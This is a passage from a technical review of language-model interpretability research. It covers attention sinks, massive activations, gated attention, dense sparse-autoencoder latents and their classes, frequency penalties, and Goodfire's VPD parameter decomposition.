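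Some models with fewer sinks also perform worse. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the size of each head from 128 dimensions to 8, the share of heads with a sink fell to 4.1%, but perplexity rose to 11.3. A learning rate that was too low also produced fewer sinks and a worse model. Smaller heads have less room to separate the sink's key from the others, but they are also worse at attention in general, so these runs don't show that losing the sinks caused the damage. Gated attention is a better test because it removes most of the sinks and gives each head another way to switch off.

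Whether a gate removes sinks depends on what sets its value and whether heads share it. A gate with fixed values left sinks in 41% to 44% of heads, and one that depended only on the token's position left them in 41%. Gates computed from the token's current vector nearly eliminated sinks, provided each head or channel had its own. When all heads shared one such gate, 31.2% of them still had a sink. Ran-Milo's task would lead us to expect gates that depend on the input to work better, since a head that must act at a trigger and stay idle elsewhere has to respond to its input.

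### How far do the results conflict?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a drop in performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place. Near a perplexity of 10, a step of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.01 in loss, so rounding could hide the 0.006 increase in loss that clipping caused in the Qwen model.

The interventions also differ. Clipping stops a model from using outliers without providing an alternative, while an extra normalisation step or a gate changes how the model can control its activations. Both groups found that gated attention greatly reduced outliers without hurting performance, so their results agree when the model has an explicit alternative.

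A model can have residual sinks even if its largest activation is small. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has no prominent massive activations and a maximum of only 38.5, yet its dimension 1572 is consistently larger than all the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the largest activation rather than residual sinks, so some of their models may still have used a moderately large dimension to rescale the rest.

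The Dynamic Tanh results are harder to reconcile. It raised perplexity by about 29% in the Qwen experiments but didn't raise it at all in the 7B models. The learning rate may explain some of the difference. The standard Qwen model trained at 0.0043, but the version with Dynamic Tanh diverged at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005. The 7B models trained at 0.0003, which is lower still. Rescaling may mainly keep training stable at high learning rates, in which case its benefit wouldn't show at lower ones. The models also differ in size and other settings, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

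The Qwen runs with gates give some support to the idea. Gated attention allowed the Dynamic Tanh model to train stably at the standard learning rate, although its lowest loss, 2.041, came at a rate of 0.002. Adding another gate after each Dynamic Tanh step reduced the loss to 1.969, close to that of the standard model. The model needed almost no normalisation as long as it had another way to rescale.

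### Other ways to switch a head off

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko et al., 2023) had already used a gate on the attention output. The paper aimed to remove outliers because they make it hard to store activations in few bits. The gate was one of its methods for "helping attention heads do nothing", as its subtitle puts it.

The Qwen team later tested gates in the 15-billion-parameter model whose first token received 46.7% of the attention without them. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a separate gate for each head reduced this share to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads reduced the activations too, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. The gated model performed better on texts longer than those it was trained on, scoring 58.8 on a test with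 128,000 tokens, while the ungated model scored 31.7.

Gates seem to work less well when they are added after training. When Shi and colleagues added them to trained Qwen3 models and then fine-tuned the models, accuracy was consistently lower than with their own method of weakening sinks. They suggest that the new gates disrupt what the model has already learned.

Another solution is to build the sink into softmax. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, adds a learned term to the denominator, which can be written as

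$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where *s* is an attention score and *b* is the learned sink's score. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one, and no token has to hold the rest. A simpler version fixes *b* at zero, so that the extra term is 1. Su and colleagues' review reports that this reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

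In GPT-OSS, Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but residual sinks remained. This makes sense because the learned term changes only softmax, while residual sinks act through RMSNorm. The model still has a sink in a broader sense, since the learned term has the same function as the extra key in Gu and colleagues' small models.

### Massive activations where attention needs them

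Hybrid models provide another test, because only some of their layers use softmax attention. The rest use linear attention, which stores the text so far in a fixed-size summary. If massive activations mainly serve softmax attention, they should appear mostly around the layers that use it.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in models with five types of linear attention. When one layer in twelve used softmax attention, the activations of the main sink token peaked immediately before that layer in at least 99.4% of cases. An update of the opposite sign then largely cancelled the peak. In small models trained with a single softmax layer at different depths, the peak moved with the layer.

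The activations dropped less between softmax layers when a model had more of those layers. In one family of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the average level between peaks was 18% of the lower neighbouring peak when one layer in twelve used softmax, and 78% when one in three did. An ordinary transformer may therefore have a long plateau because nearly every layer uses the same values. The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

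Gates on the softmax layers made the peaks much smaller, but small peaks persisted throughout training. They also appear in Qwen3.5, which has such gates built in. Gates may therefore take over most of the function of massive activations without ending the model's use of them.

The peaks were still important in hybrid models without these gates. In six such models, Su and colleagues set the four largest values on the first token to zero before every softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, and the largest drops were on tasks that required finding a fact in a long text. Zeroing four random values instead made little difference in the two models where they tried it.

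## Are sparse-autoencoder latents that fire on many tokens training errors or real signals?

Latents are part of the autoencoder, unlike sinks, massive activations and residual sinks, which are part of the model itself. When a latent fires on a third of all tokens, the cause could therefore be in either the autoencoder or the model.

At first, many researchers suspected that dense latents, which fire on many tokens, were training errors, because they aren't sparse and are often hard to interpret. EleutherAI, a research group, scored explanations of more than 7,000 latents by how well they predicted where each latent fires, and the latents with low scores fired more often. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency band had a clear interpretation in a model of protein structure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and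 colleagues pointed out that the usual average score can hide this problem, because it weights all latents equally, no matter how often they fire. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), two researchers write that they had often assumed dense activations were just noise.

### Early observations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents in many autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same latents recurred across autoencoders that differed in size and training. The two densest were always a latent that grows stronger towards the end of the text (active on about 40% of tokens) and one that grows stronger towards the beginning (about 35%). The third, active on about 30%, responded to the first token with a value nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. It also fired weakly on later tokens, with no pattern the researchers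 could recognise. The last recurring latent, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves.

Some of these latents were paired with a second latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. The one that fired less often always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that training had failed to find the best solution, and that the second latent existed only to cancel spurious firings of the first.

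An autoencoder's settings can produce dense latents. When Gao and colleagues let 512 latents fire at once on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many latents became dense and harder to interpret. With that many active latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well by learning their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and using them on most tokens.

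At ordinary settings, only a tiny fraction of latents are dense. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents, or about 79, fired on more than 10% of tokens. These tended to be less interpretable than the rest, though this tendency was weaker in sparser autoencoders.

A few dense latents can account for a good share of a sparse autoencoder's activity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report figures for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that imply about 105 of the 16,384 latents are dense. Each of these fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them.

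### Removing the dense directions and training again

If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, a new autoencoder should still develop them after the directions of the original dense latents are removed from its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK autoencoder, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents (all weighted sums of their directions) from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder on activations from which they had instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

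The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

This is good evidence that dense latents are not purely a product of training. They form only if something in Gemma's activations is present on many tokens, rather than because the autoencoder makes a fixed number of its latents dense regardless of its input.

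### Why dense latents come in pairs

The opposites that Gao and colleagues noticed turn out to be common. To measure them, Sun and colleagues gave each latent *i* an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\Big[\cos\big(W_{enc}^{(i)},W_{enc}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(W_{dec}^{(i)},W_{dec}^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

The score compares a latent's encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent. If both cosines with another latent are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, in other layers of Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

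This is likely because a latent's activation can't be negative, so it can push the reconstruction only one way along its direction. Representing a quantity that varies in both directions around a typical value takes two latents.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that when the data consist of a single variable and the sparsity penalty is small, the best solution is to set a constant offset at the median and use one latent for the values above it and another for those below. The penalty applies to each value's distance from the offset, but not to the offset itself. Suppose the values are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12. With an offset of 0, a single latent can represent them all, but it fires on four of the five and its activations add up to 20. With an offset of 2, the median, each of the two latents fires on two of the five values, and the total falls to 16, the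 lowest that any offset allows.

If more than half the values equal the minimum, as in 0, 0, 0, 5 and 12, the median is the minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise two are needed, and neither can fire more than half the time, which agrees with the observed range of 10% to 50%. Together, the two can be active on nearly every token, so the firing frequency of a single latent understates how often the model uses the direction.

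Dorrell's result implies that even a perfectly trained autoencoder would have pairs, so optimisation failure isn't needed to explain them in general. Gao and colleagues could still be right about particular latents, such as the first-token latent, which also fires weakly and without a pattern on later tokens.

The autoencoder therefore creates the split into two latents, even when the quantity they represent is real. Autoencoders that permit negative activations, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), can represent both ends of a direction with one latent. Anthropic's researchers looked for opposite pairs among the densest features of a 30-million-feature transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward block's output instead of reconstructing the activations it reads, and found none. The two features most complementary in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a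 cosine similarity of only −0.14.

### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what dense latents in Gemma 2 2B respond to. They used Google's public JumpReLU autoencoders, one per layer with about 16,000 latents each, and sorted the dense latents with automatic tests:

| Class | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
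| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Over 75% of steering changes go the right way |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how certain the model is | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where it barely affects token scores |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts firing with a score above 0.75 |
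| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

The evidence for the position class comes from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For each dense latent, the researchers measured how far the residual stream extends along the latent's direction and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Sentence and paragraph latents are most common before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent didn't respond to line breaks the researchers inserted, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries. These tests are correlational, but position information would clearly help a model predict text, since a full stop is more likely twenty words into a sentence than two.

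Latents that track meaningful words are most common in the earliest layers. The researchers ran about 200,000 tokens of the part-of-speech-tagged Brown Corpus through the model. They scored each latent by averaging the share of tokens it fires on that are meaningful words and the share of the remaining tokens that are not. Many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for chance. Narrower categories such as "verb" predicted firing less well. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that identifying a part of speech takes a small group of latents, and that the groups are larger for open classes of words. A single latent is therefore unlikely to match a grammatical category exactly.

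Anthropic's transcoder provides some independent evidence for this class. Anthropic's researchers found plausible interpretations of six of its ten densest features, including one for content words, one for line breaks and one for commas. They were surprised that such features had survived in a dictionary of 30 million features, because they expected training to split them into rarer ones.

Alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer. One fires on 16% of tokens and promotes tokens that begin with R, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with that letter. Of the 114 latents in this layer that pass the test, 21 are dense, and they make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The others fire less often and are often more specific, such as one for tokens that begin with "br". The researchers inferred these effects from the weights and didn't intervene on the latents. Such inferences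 can be wrong. For example, the latent for "primary" had little effect when Arad and colleagues amplified it. The inferences are more reliable in the last layer because only a normalisation step and the final conversion into token scores come after it.

The principal-component class is small. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) had reported that dense latents align with the directions of greatest variance, so they could simply be the autoencoder's way of covering those directions. In the fuller study, however, one pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, and the other dense latents lie mostly outside even the top five. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not remove this pair or add many like it, and nobody has found a clear interpretation of it.

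### A topic that changes from text to text

Context-binding latents, one of the six classes, are dense latents in the middle layers that fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Within a text, each seems to have a specific topic, but the topic differs between texts. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

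Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model continued the text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's direction from the last token's residual stream and added it back at twice the strength reached earlier in the text. A second language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled more, or whether it was unclear.

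If steering had no effect on the topic, about half of the changes in verdict should go in the expected direction. The actual share was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12. The researchers then repeated the judging with passages from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 pairs they list, which were among the most successful, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

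A latent with one fixed meaning should fire on related passages in every text, so its passages from other texts should still help the judge. The sharp rise suggests that these latents instead mark whatever the current topic is, somewhat like a program variable whose value changes over time. The researchers admit that the latents might have a fixed meaning too abstract for them or the judge to recognise. Passages from the same text also share names and vocabulary with the continuation, which would make them easier to match for any latent. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the rise this overlap explains.

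### Directions that regulate certainty

A language model computes token scores by multiplying its final vector by a matrix called the unembedding. Some directions, which form what researchers call a quasi-nullspace, have very little effect on the scores. Earlier work found that these directions make up a substantial part of the residual stream's length.

In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least effect. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.07. Only 0.4% of latents scored above 0.2, but three-quarters of these were dense, and they included 40% of the layer's dense latents.

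A direction with almost no direct effect on the scores can still change the prediction through normalisation. Suppose the three possible next tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.64 bits. If the model then adds a large value in the quasi-nullspace that doubles the divisor in RMSNorm, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits. The ranking of the tokens is the same, but the prediction is less certain.

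This could explain why the entropy of Gemma's output changed when the researchers ablated some of these directions by holding the residual stream constant along them. They tested one latent from each strongly aligned pair on 10,000 tokens, and some of these ablations changed the entropy far more than ablating any of 50 random latents did. Ablating the direction of latent 14325 had the largest effect, lowering the entropy. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite also correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

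They then repeated the ablation while keeping the RMSNorm divisor at its original value. The change in entropy shrank substantially, so most of the direction's effect passes through the divisor rather than acting directly on the token scores. A residual sink also rescales the other dimensions through this divisor.

Other nullspace latents barely affected entropy. The researchers speculate that some of them carry the attention-sink signal, which earlier work also found in the quasi-nullspace.

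### Which of them are bookkeeping?

Of the six classes, the nullspace latents that change entropy are the clearest case of bookkeeping, because they set a scale and have no subject matter. Unlike massive activations, which can be replaced with their average value without hurting the model's performance, these latents vary with the text because the model is more certain in some places than in others.

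Position and meaningful-word latents represent very general facts about the input, of a kind that applies to any text. They carry information that a constant offset or scale would not, which is evidence against the view that frequent activity is usually bookkeeping. Alphabet latents are more specific, but they describe the model's output rather than its input. If the steering results are reliable, context-binding latents are the most likely of these to represent content in the ordinary sense.

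The principal-component pair is hard to classify as a training error or a real signal, and so are some dense latents whose directions are very similar to the autoencoder's constant offset. The latter might adjust the size of that offset from token to token, in which case they would serve a function in the autoencoder rather than in Gemma.

The six classes together account for less than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues examined. Even that share may overstate how many are understood, since a latent can pass the nullspace test because of its direction without anyone knowing what it does. Most of the interpretation also comes from a single model, with one autoencoder per layer. The unexplained majority might contain more signals like these or more bookkeeping, so the six classes don't show which is more common.

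### What the retraining experiment can't show

The retraining experiment shows that Gemma's activations contain a subspace that makes an autoencoder learn dense latents, but not that each dense latent corresponds to one thing the model represents.

A dense latent could be a blend of many rare features. Suppose 300 unrelated features each occur independently on 0.1% of tokens, and their directions share a component. At least one of them is present on about 26% of tokens, so a latent that responds to the shared component would be dense even though each feature is rare. Removing the latent's direction would stop it from coming back, as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they don't have a way to tell which.

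The dense latents also change when researchers repeat the training with different random starting weights. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the autoencoders find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Latents in general vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them when their starting weights differed.

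Dense latents are especially likely to vary in this way, because the sparsity penalty barely constrains which directions they use. Suppose two features are at right angles, and the autoencoder can use either their true directions or directions rotated by 45 degrees from them. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 3, the total activation is 3 with the true directions and about 4.2 with the rotated ones. Rare features often appear alone, so the true directions give them a lower average penalty. If both features are present, with values of 3 and 4, the total activation is 7 with the true directions and only about 5.7 with the rotated ones. For two independent, normally distributed quantities with equal spread, the average total activation is the same at every angle.

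Gemma's position latents may mix signals in this way. Latents that correlate with distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with distance from the last line break. This could be because the two distances are related in ordinary text, or because each latent combines two separate signals.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, demonstrated the same effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 each had their own direction and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders with different starting weights recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. In 96 autoencoders for GPT-2, the researchers also found that latents which rarely reappeared still spanned a reproducible subspace. Because those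 latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, this result supports the general mechanism but isn't direct evidence about dense latents.

The automatic explanations that researchers use to label latents don't show whether a latent is a real signal or a training error. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few latents reappeared from one run to the next, but explanations of them could still get high scores.

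Retraining also can't show whether the model uses the dense subspace, because the researchers removed it only from the autoencoder's training data and never ran Gemma without it. The evidence that the model uses it comes from the steering and entropy tests, which intervened on the line that a pair of latents shares. These tests suggest that the model uses that line, but they don't show that its two halves are separate units.

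## How does firing frequency mislead an interpretation?

Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, yet carry information about position or topic. Researchers still often use frequency as a shortcut, skipping parts that are always active, labeling a part by the tokens that activate it, or training autoencoders to have fewer frequent latents. Each habit can produce a wrong account of what a model does. Some of the clearest examples come from a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations.

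### An always-on pair with a clear job

The method is called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it at Goodfire, an interpretability company, with outside collaborators. VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

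Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends in one direction, *V*, and adds that multiple of another vector, *U*, to the output. If the dot product of the input with *V* is 3, the subcomponent adds 3*U*.

Training is designed to find subcomponents that are needed as rarely as possible. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights might encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact from the weights should do no harm on a prompt that doesn't involve it. A second network learns to predict a "causal importance" between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every token. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, while 1 means that all of it is needed.

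Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which only 205 are causally important on an average token. But in the attention block of layer 1 (counting from zero), query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Seeing either one active reveals almost nothing about the text, so a researcher looking for meaningful parts might well skip both.

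Together, however, they make several heads attend to recent tokens. The attention score between a token *t* and an earlier token *s* is a sum over all pairs of query and key subcomponents. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot h_t)\; m_{cc'}(t-s)\; (V_{c'}\cdot h_s)$$

where *h* is a token's normalised vector and *m* measures how well the query and key subcomponents match in a given head. The match depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys. For subcomponents 316 and 329, it is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Even if both had exactly the same activation on every token, the pair would still favour recent tokens.

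Suppose 12 tokens have equal attention scores, and the pair adds 4 to the score of the previous token and 2 to the score of the one before that. The previous token then gets 76% of the attention and the one before it gets 10%. Without the pair, each token would get 8.3%.

Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent on its own had no distinguishable effect. Subtracting just this pair's contribution from the attention scores made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. The pair is active nearly all the time, has a job that a person can state, and is necessary for that job. It is a good counterexample to the idea that constantly active parts are bookkeeping, though it comes from a small model and these tests measured attention rather than predictions.

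Specific predictions can depend on general-purpose parts like these. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced one of the main paths behind this prediction. Along this path, the layer 3 attention block carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". It does this using query and key subcomponents that are almost always important. Removing the subcomponent that writes this information at "lost" changed the top prediction to "his". A researcher who filtered out frequent parts before tracing the path would find the information at both words but not how it moved between them.

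A subcomponent that is always active can also contribute to a computation that happens only sometimes. Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". The pair's contribution to the attention score is a product, so it varies with the key even if the query hardly changes. In most heads, this pair increases attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. This is inferred from the pair's contributions on individual prompts, so the evidence is weaker than for the recent-token pair.

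The same model also has a subcomponent that does look like bookkeeping. For the prompt "< u , v >", the model normally gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues identified the subcomponents that help it make this prediction. Removing all but one of those in the output matrix of layer 3's attention block lowered the probability only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one, which they call a "bias", essentially destroyed the prediction. They think it sets the typical size of activations and has no sophisticated role of its own. Both this subcomponent and the recent-token pair are necessary, but only the pair's function can be described in terms of the text.

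### Responding to a word without affecting the output

Bushnaq and colleagues also define a second measure, subcomponent activation:

$$a_c = \|U_c\|\,(V_c\cdot h)$$

A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly the input drives it, whether or not anything later depends on the result. The activation includes the length of *U* because the method doesn't fix the lengths of *U* and *V* separately. Many activations probably have no effect on the output. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and unrelated inputs can activate the same subcomponent.

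Activation and causal importance often agree. In "I'd like to do something like this", a subcomponent that responds to verbs has an activation of 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and its causal importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its causal importance is 0.

Query subcomponent 308 in layer 1 can activate strongly without being important. Most forms of "to be" activate it strongly, as do other linking verbs such as "seems". But it is mainly important when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is" or "makes it seem". When the verb follows "he", "she" or "they", the subcomponent is usually unimportant, even though its activation is high.

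The formula for the attention score explains the difference. A query subcomponent can affect attention only through its product with a key subcomponent. Two key subcomponents match query subcomponent 308 particularly well. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Suppose the query activation is 4 and the match is 0.25. If "there" gives the key an activation of 4, the pair adds 4 to that token's score, which multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 55. If "she" gives the key an activation of only 0.1, the same query activation adds 0.1 to the score and multiplies the relative weight by about 1.1.

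This subcomponent helps detect "it" or "there" followed by a linking verb, but a researcher who looked only at the tokens that activate it would probably call it a detector for "to be". The first description is more accurate but still approximate, because the subcomponent often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It also doesn't distinguish the "it" in "It is unusual", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "It is mine".

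Causal importance is a better measure of use, but its values are predictions from a trained network and can be wrong. Running the model with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. The predicted importances therefore miss a good deal of what the model uses.

Even with a causal measure of importance, how often a subcomponent fires depends on the threshold. With a cutoff of zero, a subcomponent can look frequently active because of many tiny values. Raising the cutoff to 0.1 increased the error only from 2.94 to 2.95, so these values contribute very little. Ignoring them also made the subcomponents much more coherent, as judged by a language model that tried to spot an unrelated example among texts on which a subcomponent was important.

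### Penalising frequent latents

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder to learn fewer latents that fire frequently. Smith and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did this because such latents often seemed uninterpretable and the usual penalty does little to prevent them.

JumpReLU autoencoders normally use an L0 penalty, which counts the latents that fire on each token. Averaged over many tokens, this count equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so the penalty doesn't depend on how those frequencies are distributed. It is the same for ten latents that each fire on 10% of tokens as for one that fires on 91% and nine that each fire on 1%. The penalty therefore doesn't specifically discourage a dense latent that helps reconstruction.

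Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency *p*. The resulting penalty can be written as

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where λ sets its overall strength and *p*₀ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. With *p*₀ at 10% and λ at 1, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs 0.011, barely more than under the L0 penalty. A latent that fires on 40% costs 2.0 instead of 0.4. The researchers kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty is too lenient on rare latents. It narrows the whole distribution around its average, so both very frequent and very rare latents disappear.

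The penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard L0 penalty at the same average number of active latents. It still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

The researchers scored interpretability by how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicted that latent's activations on new texts. The effect of the penalty depended on how they averaged the scores. When every latent counted equally, the scores showed no clear pattern, and the JumpReLU autoencoders did slightly worse than the others. When latents counted in proportion to their firing frequency, the new penalty tended to score higher than the standard one, although Gated autoencoders scored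 best when few latents were active.

Weighting interpretability scores by firing frequency keeps many rare, interpretable latents from hiding a smaller number of frequent, uninterpretable ones. If 97,000 of an autoencoder's latents each responded to one pair of words, while 3,000 uninterpretable ones did nearly all the reconstruction, the unweighted average would be excellent even though most of the activity on a typical token would be unexplained. However, weighting also makes frequent latents look like the main problem, so removing them can raise the score even if they represented something real. Frequent latents did score lower on average, but some autoencoders trained with the new penalty still had latents that were both frequent and interpretable.

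Google DeepMind later used a related penalty in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders and similar tools for its Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe two penalties that are easy to confuse. The main one is quadratic in the number of active latents on a token, written ‖*f*‖₀, and pulls it towards a target *L*\*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|f(x)\|_0-L^*\right)^2$$

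With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is the same for 40 as for 60. Like the ordinary L0 penalty, it depends only on how many latents fire, not on whether the same ones fire on every token. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release post, reports that this second penalty prevented such latents from forming.

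If the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders have hardly any dense latents, that doesn't show that Gemma 3 has fewer persistent signals than Gemma 2, because the training penalty would produce the same result even if Gemma 3 had just as many.

### Is the tidier dictionary more accurate?

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that frequent latents might span a real dense subspace or belong to a common feature with several dimensions. In either case, they would fire often and be hard to interpret individually. Splitting them into rarer latents could take the autoencoder further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. The commenter also asked why the spread of firing frequencies should matter, since the usual sparsity penalty is related to finding a short description of the activations and the new term had no comparable justification.

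The team had raised a similar concern in the post, warning that the penalty might simply split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. Under the formula, splitting a latent that fires on 40% of tokens into four that each fire on a different 10% leaves the L0 penalty at 0.4 but lowers the new penalty from 2.0 to 0.8.

The split latents can even be easy to interpret. Suppose feature A means that a token is inside a quotation, and is present on 40% of tokens. Feature B marks questions and, in this text, occurs only inside quotations, on half of those tokens. If each feature always has the same strength, two sets of latents reconstruct the activations equally well:

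| Latents | Firing frequencies | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quotation" and "question" | 40% and 20% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| "Quoted question" and "other quoted text" | 20% and 20% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Both penalties favour the second set, the quadratic one much more strongly. The new latents are rarer and have simple descriptions, so they could get excellent interpretability scores. But if the model represents quotation and question separately, neither latent matches a feature of the model, and no single latent represents quotation any more.

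The L0 column shows that ordinary sparsity can cause the same error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder learns incorrect features if the average number of active latents is set wrongly. Fewer active latents are not always better, because when the number is too low, the autoencoder improves reconstruction by mixing features that tend to occur together.

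A team member agreed with the reader that such a failure was quite plausible, and said the team had published the method as an idea for others to try, not as a proven improvement. Another reply was that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted this but doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure what people care about.

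Later evidence shows that the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B span a real subspace of the activations, and that even latents from a model with random weights can get high explanation scores. Smith and colleagues also hadn't tested their autoencoders on steering or probing, which might have shown whether the new latents were more useful. The penalty may still help if some dense latents are noisy mixtures, but a higher explanation score isn't enough to show that it removed those and kept the real signals.

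### VPD's milder penalty

VPD also penalises frequency, but for a different reason. Two circuits that the model uses on different tokens can sometimes fit in a single subcomponent, because their sum is still a matrix of the same simple form. A penalty on total causal importance does not discourage this. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of it in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to have one job when its activation was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative.

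They therefore added a penalty that makes one subcomponent used on half of all tokens slightly more expensive than two used on a quarter each. It can be written as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c)$$

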